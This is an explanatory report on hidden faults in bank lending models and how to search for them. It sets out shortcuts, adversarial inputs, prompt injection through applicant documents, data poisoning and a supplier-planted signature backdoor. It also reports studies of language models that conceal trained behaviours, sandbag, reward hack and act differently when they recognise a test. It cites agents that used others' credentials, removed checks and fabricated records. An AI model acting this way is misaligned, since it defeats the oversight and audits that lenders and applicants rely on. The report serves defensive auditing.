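In April 2026, the agencies issued SR 26-2, which does not cover generative or agentic AI. The OCC announced at the time that the agencies would "in the near future" ask for public comments on model risk, including banks' use of these systems. There was no public sign of that request by early December.

The closest thing to guidance is the OCC's examiner framework of 4 November. According to Steptoe, it creates no new expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Its sample method rates each use of AI on seven factors: the consequences of the decision, whether it can be reversed, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. According to Legal 500, the examples put real-time credit decisions in the top tier, "Critical", and AI-assisted underwriting in the next,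 "High". An examiner who follows these examples would therefore expect the strictest controls when the model makes the decision and slightly looser ones when it drafts for an officer.

The OCC calls the framework a living document, expects to update it regularly, and discloses that it prepared the text with the help of AI.

Meanwhile, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that American regulators are asking whether banks can track and audit AI agents' decisions, how humans take part in key decisions, and how a bank would shut an agent down. Those questions were mainly about cybersecurity, but a lender that cannot reconstruct an agent's credit decision would also struggle to answer them.

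Two other documents touch on the subject without filling the gap. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a request for comments on technology examinations that mentions agentic AI but concerns security more than explanations. The agencies have also proposed guidance on outside suppliers, which would matter to any bank that rents its model. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, banks could match their checks to the risk of each supplier and would not face supervisory action solely for ignoring the guidance. On 13 November, the agencies extended the 16 November deadline for comments, as the Federal Reserve announced in *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

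Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observed in 2025 that financial institutions used AI mainly for internal productivity and hesitated to use it in critical activities. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, says banks usually have a governance committee, a ban on unapproved tools and a list of approved ones. It argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its generative systems, and that a bank should be able to name the person accountable for each AI agent.

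The gap in the guidance is smaller than it looks for credit, because ECOA applies to loan denials whether a language model or a scorecard makes them. Until someone shows that a language model's stated reasons are reliable for loan files, a bank is safest using the model only to extract facts that staff can check.

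## How poor understanding hides vulnerabilities

Staff can check an extracted income figure against the payslip, but for most of what a model does, lenders rely mainly on test scores. A test score is an average over the test cases, so it can miss serious faults.

Lenders usually take the test cases from the same records as the training data, so a model that depends on a quirk in those records still scores well. They also don't pick cases to make the model fail. Suppose a model wrongly approves a kind of application that makes up one in 100,000 of the total. A test on 40,000 past loans has about a 67% chance of containing no such applications, and a single one would not visibly change the AUC. But a fraudster who discovers that kind of application can submit one every day.

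### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with that answer. Researchers also call relying on shortcuts Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans picked up on his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face.

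Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two image classifiers that had both scored very well on a standard set of 9,963 pictures. They used a feature attribution method to draw heatmaps showing each pixel's share of the output. When the older type of classifier recognised a horse, the heatmap often highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag weakened the prediction, and adding one to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The test pictures came from the same collection, so relying on the tag raised the test score too.

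The other classifier, a neural network, ignored the tag but used a different shortcut. Software had padded the pictures to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network used this padding to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers missed the fault when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand, and found it only when a program sorted the heatmaps into groups.

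Mixing data from different sources makes shortcuts more likely. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a type of model that other researchers were reporting as highly accurate at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, mostly cropped from scientific publications. The negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any difference between the two collections also separated positive from negative images. The models did very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

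To find out what the models were using, the researchers took a positive and a negative image and swapped the small markers that show the left or right side of the body. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, an increase in the odds of about a million times. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

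Neither using simpler models nor training on positive and negative images from the same Spanish region reduced the loss in performance. Testing on outside data can also miss a shortcut that is present in both datasets. Patients' positions in the images differed between positive and negative cases in both, so a model that relied on position would keep part of its score. DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays in either dataset. If more men than women had the disease in both, a model could use sex as a stand-in for disease and pass the outside test. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

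### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often only slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's classification of attacks, describes image classifiers that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs, and printed glasses frames that made face recognition systems confuse one person with another.

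Part of this weakness comes from combining many small effects. For example, a model might add up 1,000 features, each with a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02 in log-odds. Moving every feature by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score increases the log-odds by 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2, enough to turn a 12% probability into 50%. If the same changes went in random directions, they would mostly cancel out and typically shift the log-odds by only about 0.06. A tester who adds random noise to the test cases would therefore think the model was stable. A scorecard with three features is much less vulnerable to this, because small changes in three numbers barely move the total.

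Another possible explanation, which Vassilev and colleagues mention for images, is that models rely on "non-robust features", patterns that do not match what people see. On this account, the patterns predict the right answer even on new data, so the model scores well on tests, but they are so faint that a small change to the input can erase or reverse them. If this is right, collecting better data would remove many shortcuts but not this weakness, because there is nothing wrong with the data.

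Attackers can fool a model without seeing inside it. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent attack techniques often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, and that an input that fools one model may also fool another. Real attackers often use cruder methods. Among 4,600 cases that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, made with tricks such as cropping or blurring images.

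Researchers showed in 2013 that small, deliberate changes to an input can make a neural network give the wrong answer, and nobody has found a complete remedy. Adversarial training, one of the most promising defences, adds altered examples with their correct answers to the training data, but it usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary cases. Many other defences seemed to work until researchers attacked them properly, and one team defeated 13 of them.

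Applicants for credit have little control over their credit bureau records, but they fill in the application form and supply the documents. If a language model reads those documents, an applicant could add a sentence that the model treats as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, and advise designers to assume that it can happen whenever a model reads untrusted material. This is another reason to have the model fill in a few fixed fields that staff can check. A planted sentence could still lead the model to enter a false income, but it could not directly approve the loan.

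### Poisoned data

Poisoning means tampering with the training data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, poisoning that makes a model worse for everyone usually shows up in ordinary performance figures, but poisoning that affects only a few chosen inputs hardly changes them.

Language models are vulnerable to planted text because their makers collect much of the training data from the public web, where anyone can post. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of that data, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text), 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the size used in the experiments below.

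For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. They added poisoned documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

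The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. The researchers trained a model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well as before on standard benchmarks, so it would have passed ordinary validation.

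These experiments cover a narrow range of behaviour. In the models trained on web-style text, the triggers caused only gibberish or a switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. Souly and colleagues also say they did not assess whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) nevertheless cites them as having shown that the backdoors do survive it, so second-hand accounts of the result may be unreliable.

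Later evidence suggests that some effects fade. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes attempts to use planted public comments to shift which of two entities a model prefers. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. But a general preference may be easier to train away than a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger, because ordinary training examples don't contain the trigger.

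A lender that fine-tunes a model on past applications is training it on text that applicants wrote. It cannot dismiss the risk of data poisoning just because any suspicious files would be a tiny share of the total.

### Backdoors

Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. Whoever trains the model can plant one in other ways, because they control the code, the parameters and the random numbers used in training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company, "Snoogle", to train a loan classifier. The classifier passes the bank's accuracy tests. But Snoogle has a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. Snoogle can then sell this service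 to applicants.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor can hide in any model if the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. Their method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can verify. Snoogle builds a signature checker into the classifier, which treats one part of the application as the message and another as the signature. An ordinary application doesn't contain a valid signature, so the classifier decides as usual. If the signature is valid, the checker sets the decision. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered and original classifiers differ. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

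If the bank could read the code, it might notice the checker. The paper's stronger result applies even if the bank has every parameter and all the training data. Snoogle runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Any efficient way to tell the resulting model from a clean one would also efficiently solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe has no efficient solution. One version of the proof relies on the difficulty of lattice problems, which also underlie some modern encryption, and another on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random network.

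This result applies only to networks with a single hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed. Most neural networks in use have more layers, and training adjusts all of them. This kind of backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an altered application beside the original can work out the key.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the guarantees of black-box and white-box undetectability are named for how much the auditor can see. Goldwasser and colleagues prove only that no efficient algorithm can find these backdoors, if their assumptions hold. Vassilev and colleagues call the backdoors "information-theoretically" undetectable, a stronger claim that would mean even unlimited computing power could not find them.

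Later researchers have tried to extend the stronger result to more realistic models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the original construction had not been tested on any real architecture. One extension covers language models, but it relies on a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls such constructions "far from practical". *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another backdoor for language models that nobody can trigger without the key, even with full access to the parameters, though an auditor might still detect the backdoor.

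An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor cannot have cryptographic protection if the model can learn the rule for its trigger only from the labels on poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover it. If the rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could recover the rule for every backdoor that worked.

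The defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which a lender is unlikely to have before an incident. Kaneko's proof also concerns working out the trigger rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists.

The supplier that trains a lender's model is a greater danger than a stranger posting on the web. Further training may not remove a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that a supplier can build a network that ordinary further training does not change at all. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor that the lender hasn't found, but only if the lender knows roughly how large an attacker's changes to the input can be. A scorecard leaves a supplier almost nowhere to hide a signature checker, since staff can add up the points themselves and compare the result with the software's.

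### What the AI Act and NIST cover

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and lists the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. This wording may differ from the version as amended in July 2026.

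The voluntary NIST classification sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knows and can control. It excludes ordinary flaws such as inaccuracy, so a security team that works only from the NIST list will not look for shortcuts.

| Fault | NIST classification | AI Act, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Not covered | Paragraph 4, as an error or fault |
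| Adversarial input | Evasion, when the model is in use | Paragraph 5, "adversarial examples" |
| Poisoned data | Poisoning, during training | Paragraph 5, "data poisoning" |
| Backdoor | Poisoning of the data or the model, including by a supplier | Paragraph 5, "data poisoning" or "model poisoning" |

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial from natural causes, and traces unintended changes in output to the model, its inputs or its training data. A validator may see only that the outputs are wrong, and has to find the cause before knowing whether anyone is to blame.

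The accuracy figure that providers must put in their instructions would not have exposed the horse classifier, whose accuracy was excellent.

Article 15 is hardest to apply to the Snoogle example. If the bank used the classifier under its own name, the duty would fall on the bank, even though its tests could not reveal the backdoor. The bank would have to rely on other precautions, such as supplying the random numbers for training and requiring proof that Snoogle used them. If the bank bought a finished product under Snoogle's name, the duty would fall on Snoogle, which planted the backdoor.

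### When a hidden fault distorts the explanation

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still mislead the applicant because of a fault nobody has noticed. Suppose a lender takes over a smaller competitor and trains a new model on both firms' past loans. The competitor made riskier loans, and its staff usually left the "time at current address" field blank, so the software recorded zero months. As a result, 40% of the defaulters in the combined data have a zero in that field, compared with 10% of the people who repaid. In a conventional scorecard, a zero would raise the log-odds of default by up to 1.39, the natural logarithm of the ratio of 40% to 10%.

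Someone who has lived in the same house for nine years applies through a broker whose form also leaves the field blank. The zero raises her log-odds of default from −2.5 to −1.11, which raises her predicted chance of default from 7.6% to 25%. The lender refuses anyone above 20%, so she is refused. Testing did not reveal the problem because the test data came from the same combined records.

The notice gives "length of residence" as the principal reason, which is specific enough under Regulation B. The reason is also faithful, because the model did score that field. It passes the replacement test too, since replacing the zero with a typical value would lower her score below the cutoff. But the refusal depends on the zero being a sign that a record came from the competitor. If the notice included the value of zero months, she could see that it was wrong. Without the value, she might conclude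 that the lender wanted more than nine years.

Anyone who read the scorecard might question why zero months earned so many points, just as doctors questioned the rule that asthma protected pneumonia patients. But a black-box model could spread the same signal over several fields that the competitor left blank, with each contributing a little under a different heading.

A shortcut can also stand in for a protected characteristic, as sex could have done in the X-ray models. Ordinary features such as occupation, working hours and types of purchase might together reveal an applicant's sex. The notice would accurately list some of the features scored, but neither the applicant nor the lender would see that together they revealed sex. Unlike a firm that manipulates its explanations to get past an auditor, the lender would be misled too.

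Backdoors like Snoogle's may never come up in an explanation, because they turn refusals into approvals and the law does not require lenders to explain approvals. A lender that only checks the reasons in its refusal letters would never look at the altered applications, so it should also examine a sample of approvals, especially loans that defaulted soon after the model rated them as safe.

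## Searching a model for hidden faults

A lender that investigates loans that defaulted soon after approval has begun to search its model for hidden faults. Other searches take more staff time and deeper access to the model, so it makes sense to start with simple ones like this.

| Search | Works on | What the searcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on data from other sources | Any model | Scores for cases with known outcomes |
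| Grouping many attributions | Any model | Scores for many altered records |
| Looking for triggers | Any model | Scores or replies for a very large number of altered inputs, and ideally the training data |
| Training probes | Neural networks | The values inside the network as it runs |
| Breaking internal activity into features or turning it into text | Neural networks, mainly language models | The same values, and a large computing budget or a ready-made tool |

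A lender that rents a language model usually sees only the text going in and coming out, so it can't carry out the last two searches itself and has to rely on what the supplier reports.

### Testing on other data

The COVID-19 models that lost half their predictive performance on Spanish X-rays failed this kind of test. A lender can often run such a test without buying data, by comparing groups of its own records.

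The lender that merged its loans with a competitor's, whose staff left the address field blank, might find that its model's AUC is 0.76 on all the test loans together, but 0.70 on its own borrowers alone and 0.69 on the competitor's alone. The gap suggests that some of the model's apparent skill comes from telling the two firms' customers apart. The competitor's loans were riskier, so a model that can identify the firm can easily rank one of the competitor's defaulters above one of the lender's good borrowers.

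The lender can then train a small model to predict which firm each record came from. If the small model predicts well, the features it relies on most are possible shortcuts, and a zero for time at current address would rank near the top.

A drop in performance on outside data doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut, because borrowers elsewhere may be harder to predict. Good performance doesn't rule out a shortcut either, as the X-ray study showed. Neither source is likely to contain a backdoor's trigger.

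### Grouping many attributions

The researchers studying the image classifiers found the aeroplane shortcut only after a program had sorted the heatmaps into groups. A lender can do the same with feature attributions. It calculates each feature's contribution for, say, 4,000 refusals, and a clustering program groups refusals with similar contributions. In the merged data, one group might contain several hundred people for whom length of residence accounts for most of the gap. Staff who opened ten of those files would see a zero for length of residence in each and the same broker's form in several.

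For this search, the lender should use the same reference profile for every applicant, or the groups may reflect differences between the profiles. It should also keep the features separate. Merging them into factors makes a better refusal notice, but it can hide a pattern spread over several blank fields, which is visible only if the fields are listed separately.

Grouping finds only faults that affect the cases in the sample, so the lender should group approvals as well as refusals.

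### Looking for triggers

A program can look for a trigger in a model that scores tabular data by changing the fields of refused applications and recording which changes lead to approval. A change that gets almost all of them approved is suspicious unless it is an obvious reason for approval, such as a much higher income.

The search is difficult because there are so many combinations to try. With 87 features and ten trial values for each, there are 870 ways to change one field of an application, 374,100 ways to change two and about 106 million ways to change three. A program that scores a million records a second could try every pair on 300 refused applications in about two minutes and every set of three in about nine hours, but every set of five would take about 35 years. Trying ten values per field could also easily miss a backdoor that responds only to a request for $5,037.

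Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, avoids trying every combination. For each category, it works out the smallest patch that would push every picture into that category. If one category needs a much smaller patch than the others, somebody has probably planted a backdoor there. The method assumes that one patch works on every picture, so it would not find the signature backdoor in the Snoogle example, where each application has a different valid signature.

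Text has even more combinations. A five-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, too many to test, so searchers try to get the model to produce clues about its own training. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours that auditors could practise finding. Some gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, so an auditor who simply chatted with them would rarely notice.

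The researchers made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The users it invented said they worked at Anthropic. From this, the auditor, an AI agent, learned what to test. The auditor then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The method needs more control over the input format than an ordinary chat service gives, but no access to the network's internals.

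If the lender holds the training data, it can search that too, for example by listing every value or phrase that occurs at least 20 times and always with the same outcome. If an attack needs 250 poisoned documents, all 250 are in the data, where a search could find them. Searching the data won't reveal a backdoor that the supplier planted through the code or the random numbers.

### Probes

As a neural network processes an input, each of its neurons produces a number called an activation. A linear probe is a simple test for whether the activations differ when a particular concept is present. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls it "the dumbest possible technique", and its simplicity is also why it takes little computation.

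Suppose a lender runs an open-weight language model that reads applicants' letters, and worries that some letters contain planted instructions. It collects 500 letters with such an instruction and the same 500 without it, and records the activations for each. If the network had only three neurons, the averages might be:

- with an instruction: (0.8, 0, 0.35)
- without one: (0.2, 0.1, 0.05)

The difference between the two averages, (0.6, −0.1, 0.3), is the probe's direction. To check a new letter with activations (0.7, 0.2, 0.4), the lender multiplies each number by the matching number in the direction and adds the results: 0.42 − 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.52. The point halfway between the averages scores 0.355 by the same calculation. The new letter scores higher, so the probe flags it.

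Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes detected when a language model with a planted backdoor was switching to its hidden behaviour. But a probe needs labelled examples, so it finds only what somebody thought to look for. It also detects correlations and, like any other model, can learn shortcuts. If the letters with planted instructions are all longer than the others, the probe may learn to detect long letters. Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information to produce its answer.

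### Features and decoded text

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. Its best-known tool, the sparse autoencoder, tries to solve the probe's main problem by finding concepts that nobody specified in advance. It rewrites a list of activations a as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

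Each d is a fixed direction, and each f, which is zero or positive, is how strongly that direction is present. Training chooses the directions to make this quantity as small as possible:

|a − Σ fᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then label each direction by reading the passages where it is strongly present. They call the directions features, meaning concepts inside the network rather than inputs such as credit utilisation.

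One behaviour in *AuditBench* was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a user raised specific legislation. In one version of the model with this behaviour, an auditing agent with ordinary chat access found it in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found it in 8 of 16, because the tool showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent started asking about laws.

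Features are often less clear than their labels. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that researchers labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to the label, and teams that mapped the same model got different results. Even a clear feature may not help find a fault. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigating agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

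Newer tools turn activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model under study. One learns to describe a list of activations in words, and the other learns to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original. It does not directly reward true or easily understood descriptions, though the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents the method as easier to use than sparse autoencoders, whose output is complex.

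Anthropic used these tools to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test, although the text it wrote never mentioned one. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the text decoded from the activations indicated a test on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

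The decoded text can also contain false claims, and its content depends on which layer of the network the tool reads. Dubach therefore argues that even a recurring theme needs independent confirmation before it counts as an audit finding. He also warns against rewarding models in training for harmless-looking decoded text, because they might learn to satisfy the reader, and the method would then lose its value for audits.

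Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers by averaging over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

### How often searches succeed

In 2025 Anthropic trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a model is scored, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then searched for it with auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three found it. The result is encouraging, but it covers only four teams and one model, and a team can't repeat the search once it knows the answer. In another 2025 experiment, inputs and outputs alone were not enough to identify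 models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

*AuditBench* replaces the teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. The 56 models cover 14 hidden behaviours. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through invented documents describing it, and then trained the models in two ways not to admit to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished with ten guesses. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right, so even these modest rates are generous:

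| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with another model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling of the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Control over the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the activations intended to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

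The tools in the second, third and fourth rows do not read the network's internals. Without another model to write varied prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat, mainly because the agent used them badly. The agent never used raw text completion in two-thirds of the attempts where it was available.

Some tools made the search worse. Models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Petri's transcripts helped with some behaviours but distracted the agent from others. The agent found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts with ordinary chat, but in only 37 with Petri.

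The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Raw text completion succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents, probably because it leads a model to write text like those documents. On models that learned from example conversations and received the stronger training in concealment, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A poisoned model would also have learned from examples, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for a lender.

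Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the behaviours they planted for their benchmark may be easier to find than faults that emerge gradually in training. They also tested mainly one base model. They think better-designed tools would do better than the ones they tested.

Nobody can calculate a success rate for audits of real models, because nobody knows how many faults there were to find. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes agents that look for bad behaviour by changing a model's tasks and surroundings, watching how it responds and adapting their next attempt. The agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were in the way, and fabricated replacement records without telling the user. These findings are useful, but they don't show what the agents missed.

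### Whether understanding a model improves its security

Inspecting a model's internals can reveal a fault whose trigger no tester would guess, which is the best argument for doing it. The sparse autoencoder did this for the models that were sceptical about AI regulation. But two of the tools that only generated varied prompts found this scepticism in 15 of 16 attempts, compared with 8 for the autoencoder. None of the inspection tools helped with the models that favoured Anthropic's staff. Inspection raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% across the easiest models to audit, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on the models with stronger training in concealment.

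Inspection has a clearer advantage when a language model can tell it is being tested, because the model may behave differently in the test than in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report on the same work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

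Models' ability to recognise tests has already undermined audits. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and saw so many signs of test recognition that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) without substantial further experiments. The same article reports that inspection showed Anthropic's Mythos model recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour with no trace in its written reasoning, so someone reading only the text would have accepted the results.

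Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers compared six models' behaviour on a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their interpretation of the test's purpose mattered most. They respected the warning 61.3% of the time when their reasoning included the correct purpose, and 22.8% when it described the test as one of resisting malicious instructions. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

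A lender that tests a language model on invented loan files could get misleading results because the model may recognize the test. Real past files are better, but OpenAI warns that a model can recognize even a replay of real work as a test if the simulated parts are inconsistent. Decoding the model's activations would at least show which test results to distrust. Few lenders can do this, so most would have to ask the model's supplier.

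For models that use tabular data, choosing a readable model helps a lender find hidden faults more than any tool for looking inside a black box. A scorecard with ten features and five bands for each has 50 numbers, and two people can question every one of them in an afternoon. With boosted trees or neural networks, the lender has to search for faults, and those searches only sometimes succeed.

### The move away from complete explanation

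The laboratories that have worked most on mechanistic interpretability have lowered their aims. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. The team now puts more weight on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning activations into text is going better. Anthropic already uses such tools for some of its monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

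One reason for the change is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that models have misbehaved in real incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators need to find out what led to them. Lindsey doesn't present the change as a loss of faith in inspection.

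Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that something like an MRI scan for AI might be possible within 5 to 10 years. That December, the DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a general move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving practical problems directly.

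Newer work has revived some of the hope. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire reported on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. He examined each neuron's positive and negative values separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main function. Some AI researchers called the result historic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers it important but oversold, and doesn't think it shows that interpretability will soon be solved. Knowing what most neurons respond to is also not yet enough to predict what billions of parameters will do together on an input nobody has tried. If a supervisor asked a bank today for a complete mechanistic explanation of a language model, even the model's maker couldn't provide one.

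### What the technical file may claim about a search

A search that finds nothing lowers the probability that a model has a hidden fault, but often not by much. Suppose a lender thinks there is a 10% chance that a supplier planted a fault, and that its search never raises a false alarm. If the search finds such faults 58% of the time, the best rate in *AuditBench*, a clean result lowers the probability to about 4.5%. If the search finds them 22% of the time, the probability falls only to about 8%.

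Repeating the search mostly finds the same easy behaviours again, because the agent's 35.5% success rate is an average over behaviours it finds almost every time and behaviours it almost never finds. On average, five attempts will therefore find a fault less often than the 89% expected if each attempt had an independent 35.5% chance of success.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests measuring a model's ability to evade detection, for instance by recognising tests or controlling what its reasoning reveals, before deciding how much to trust an assessment that finds no faults. A lender can use a simpler method to measure how well its own search works. One member of staff plants known faults in copies of the model, and colleagues who don't know what the faults are search for them. The lender should record the proportion they find alongside the result of the real search.

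Random checks can miss a fault that only a specific trigger sets off. If staff examine 3,000 randomly chosen approvals and find none that was wrong, the true rate of wrongful approvals among ordinary applicants is probably below 0.1%, but someone who knows the trigger could still be wrongly approved.

A weak entry would read "A comprehensive security audit confirmed that the model contains no hidden behaviour." No search can support that. Here is a better entry, for the invented lender with the boosted-tree model:

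From 4 to 15 May 2026 we searched version 3.2 of the model for hidden faults (test report 21). On 6,000 loans from a region we had kept out of training, the AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.74 on our usual test loans. We grouped 4,000 refusals and 4,000 approvals by the reasons for them. One group of 212 refusals depended on a blank address field. We corrected the field and retrained the model as version 3.3, and the group did not reappear. On 300 applications that version 3.3 had refused, we changed every field and every pair of fields, trying ten values for each. Only changes to income and existing debt led to approval in most cases, as we expected. To test how well the search worked, a colleague planted ten faults in copies of the model. We found all six that depended on one or two fields and none of the four that depended on more. We did not try combinations of three or more fields, so we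 don't know whether the model contains a fault that depends on three or more.

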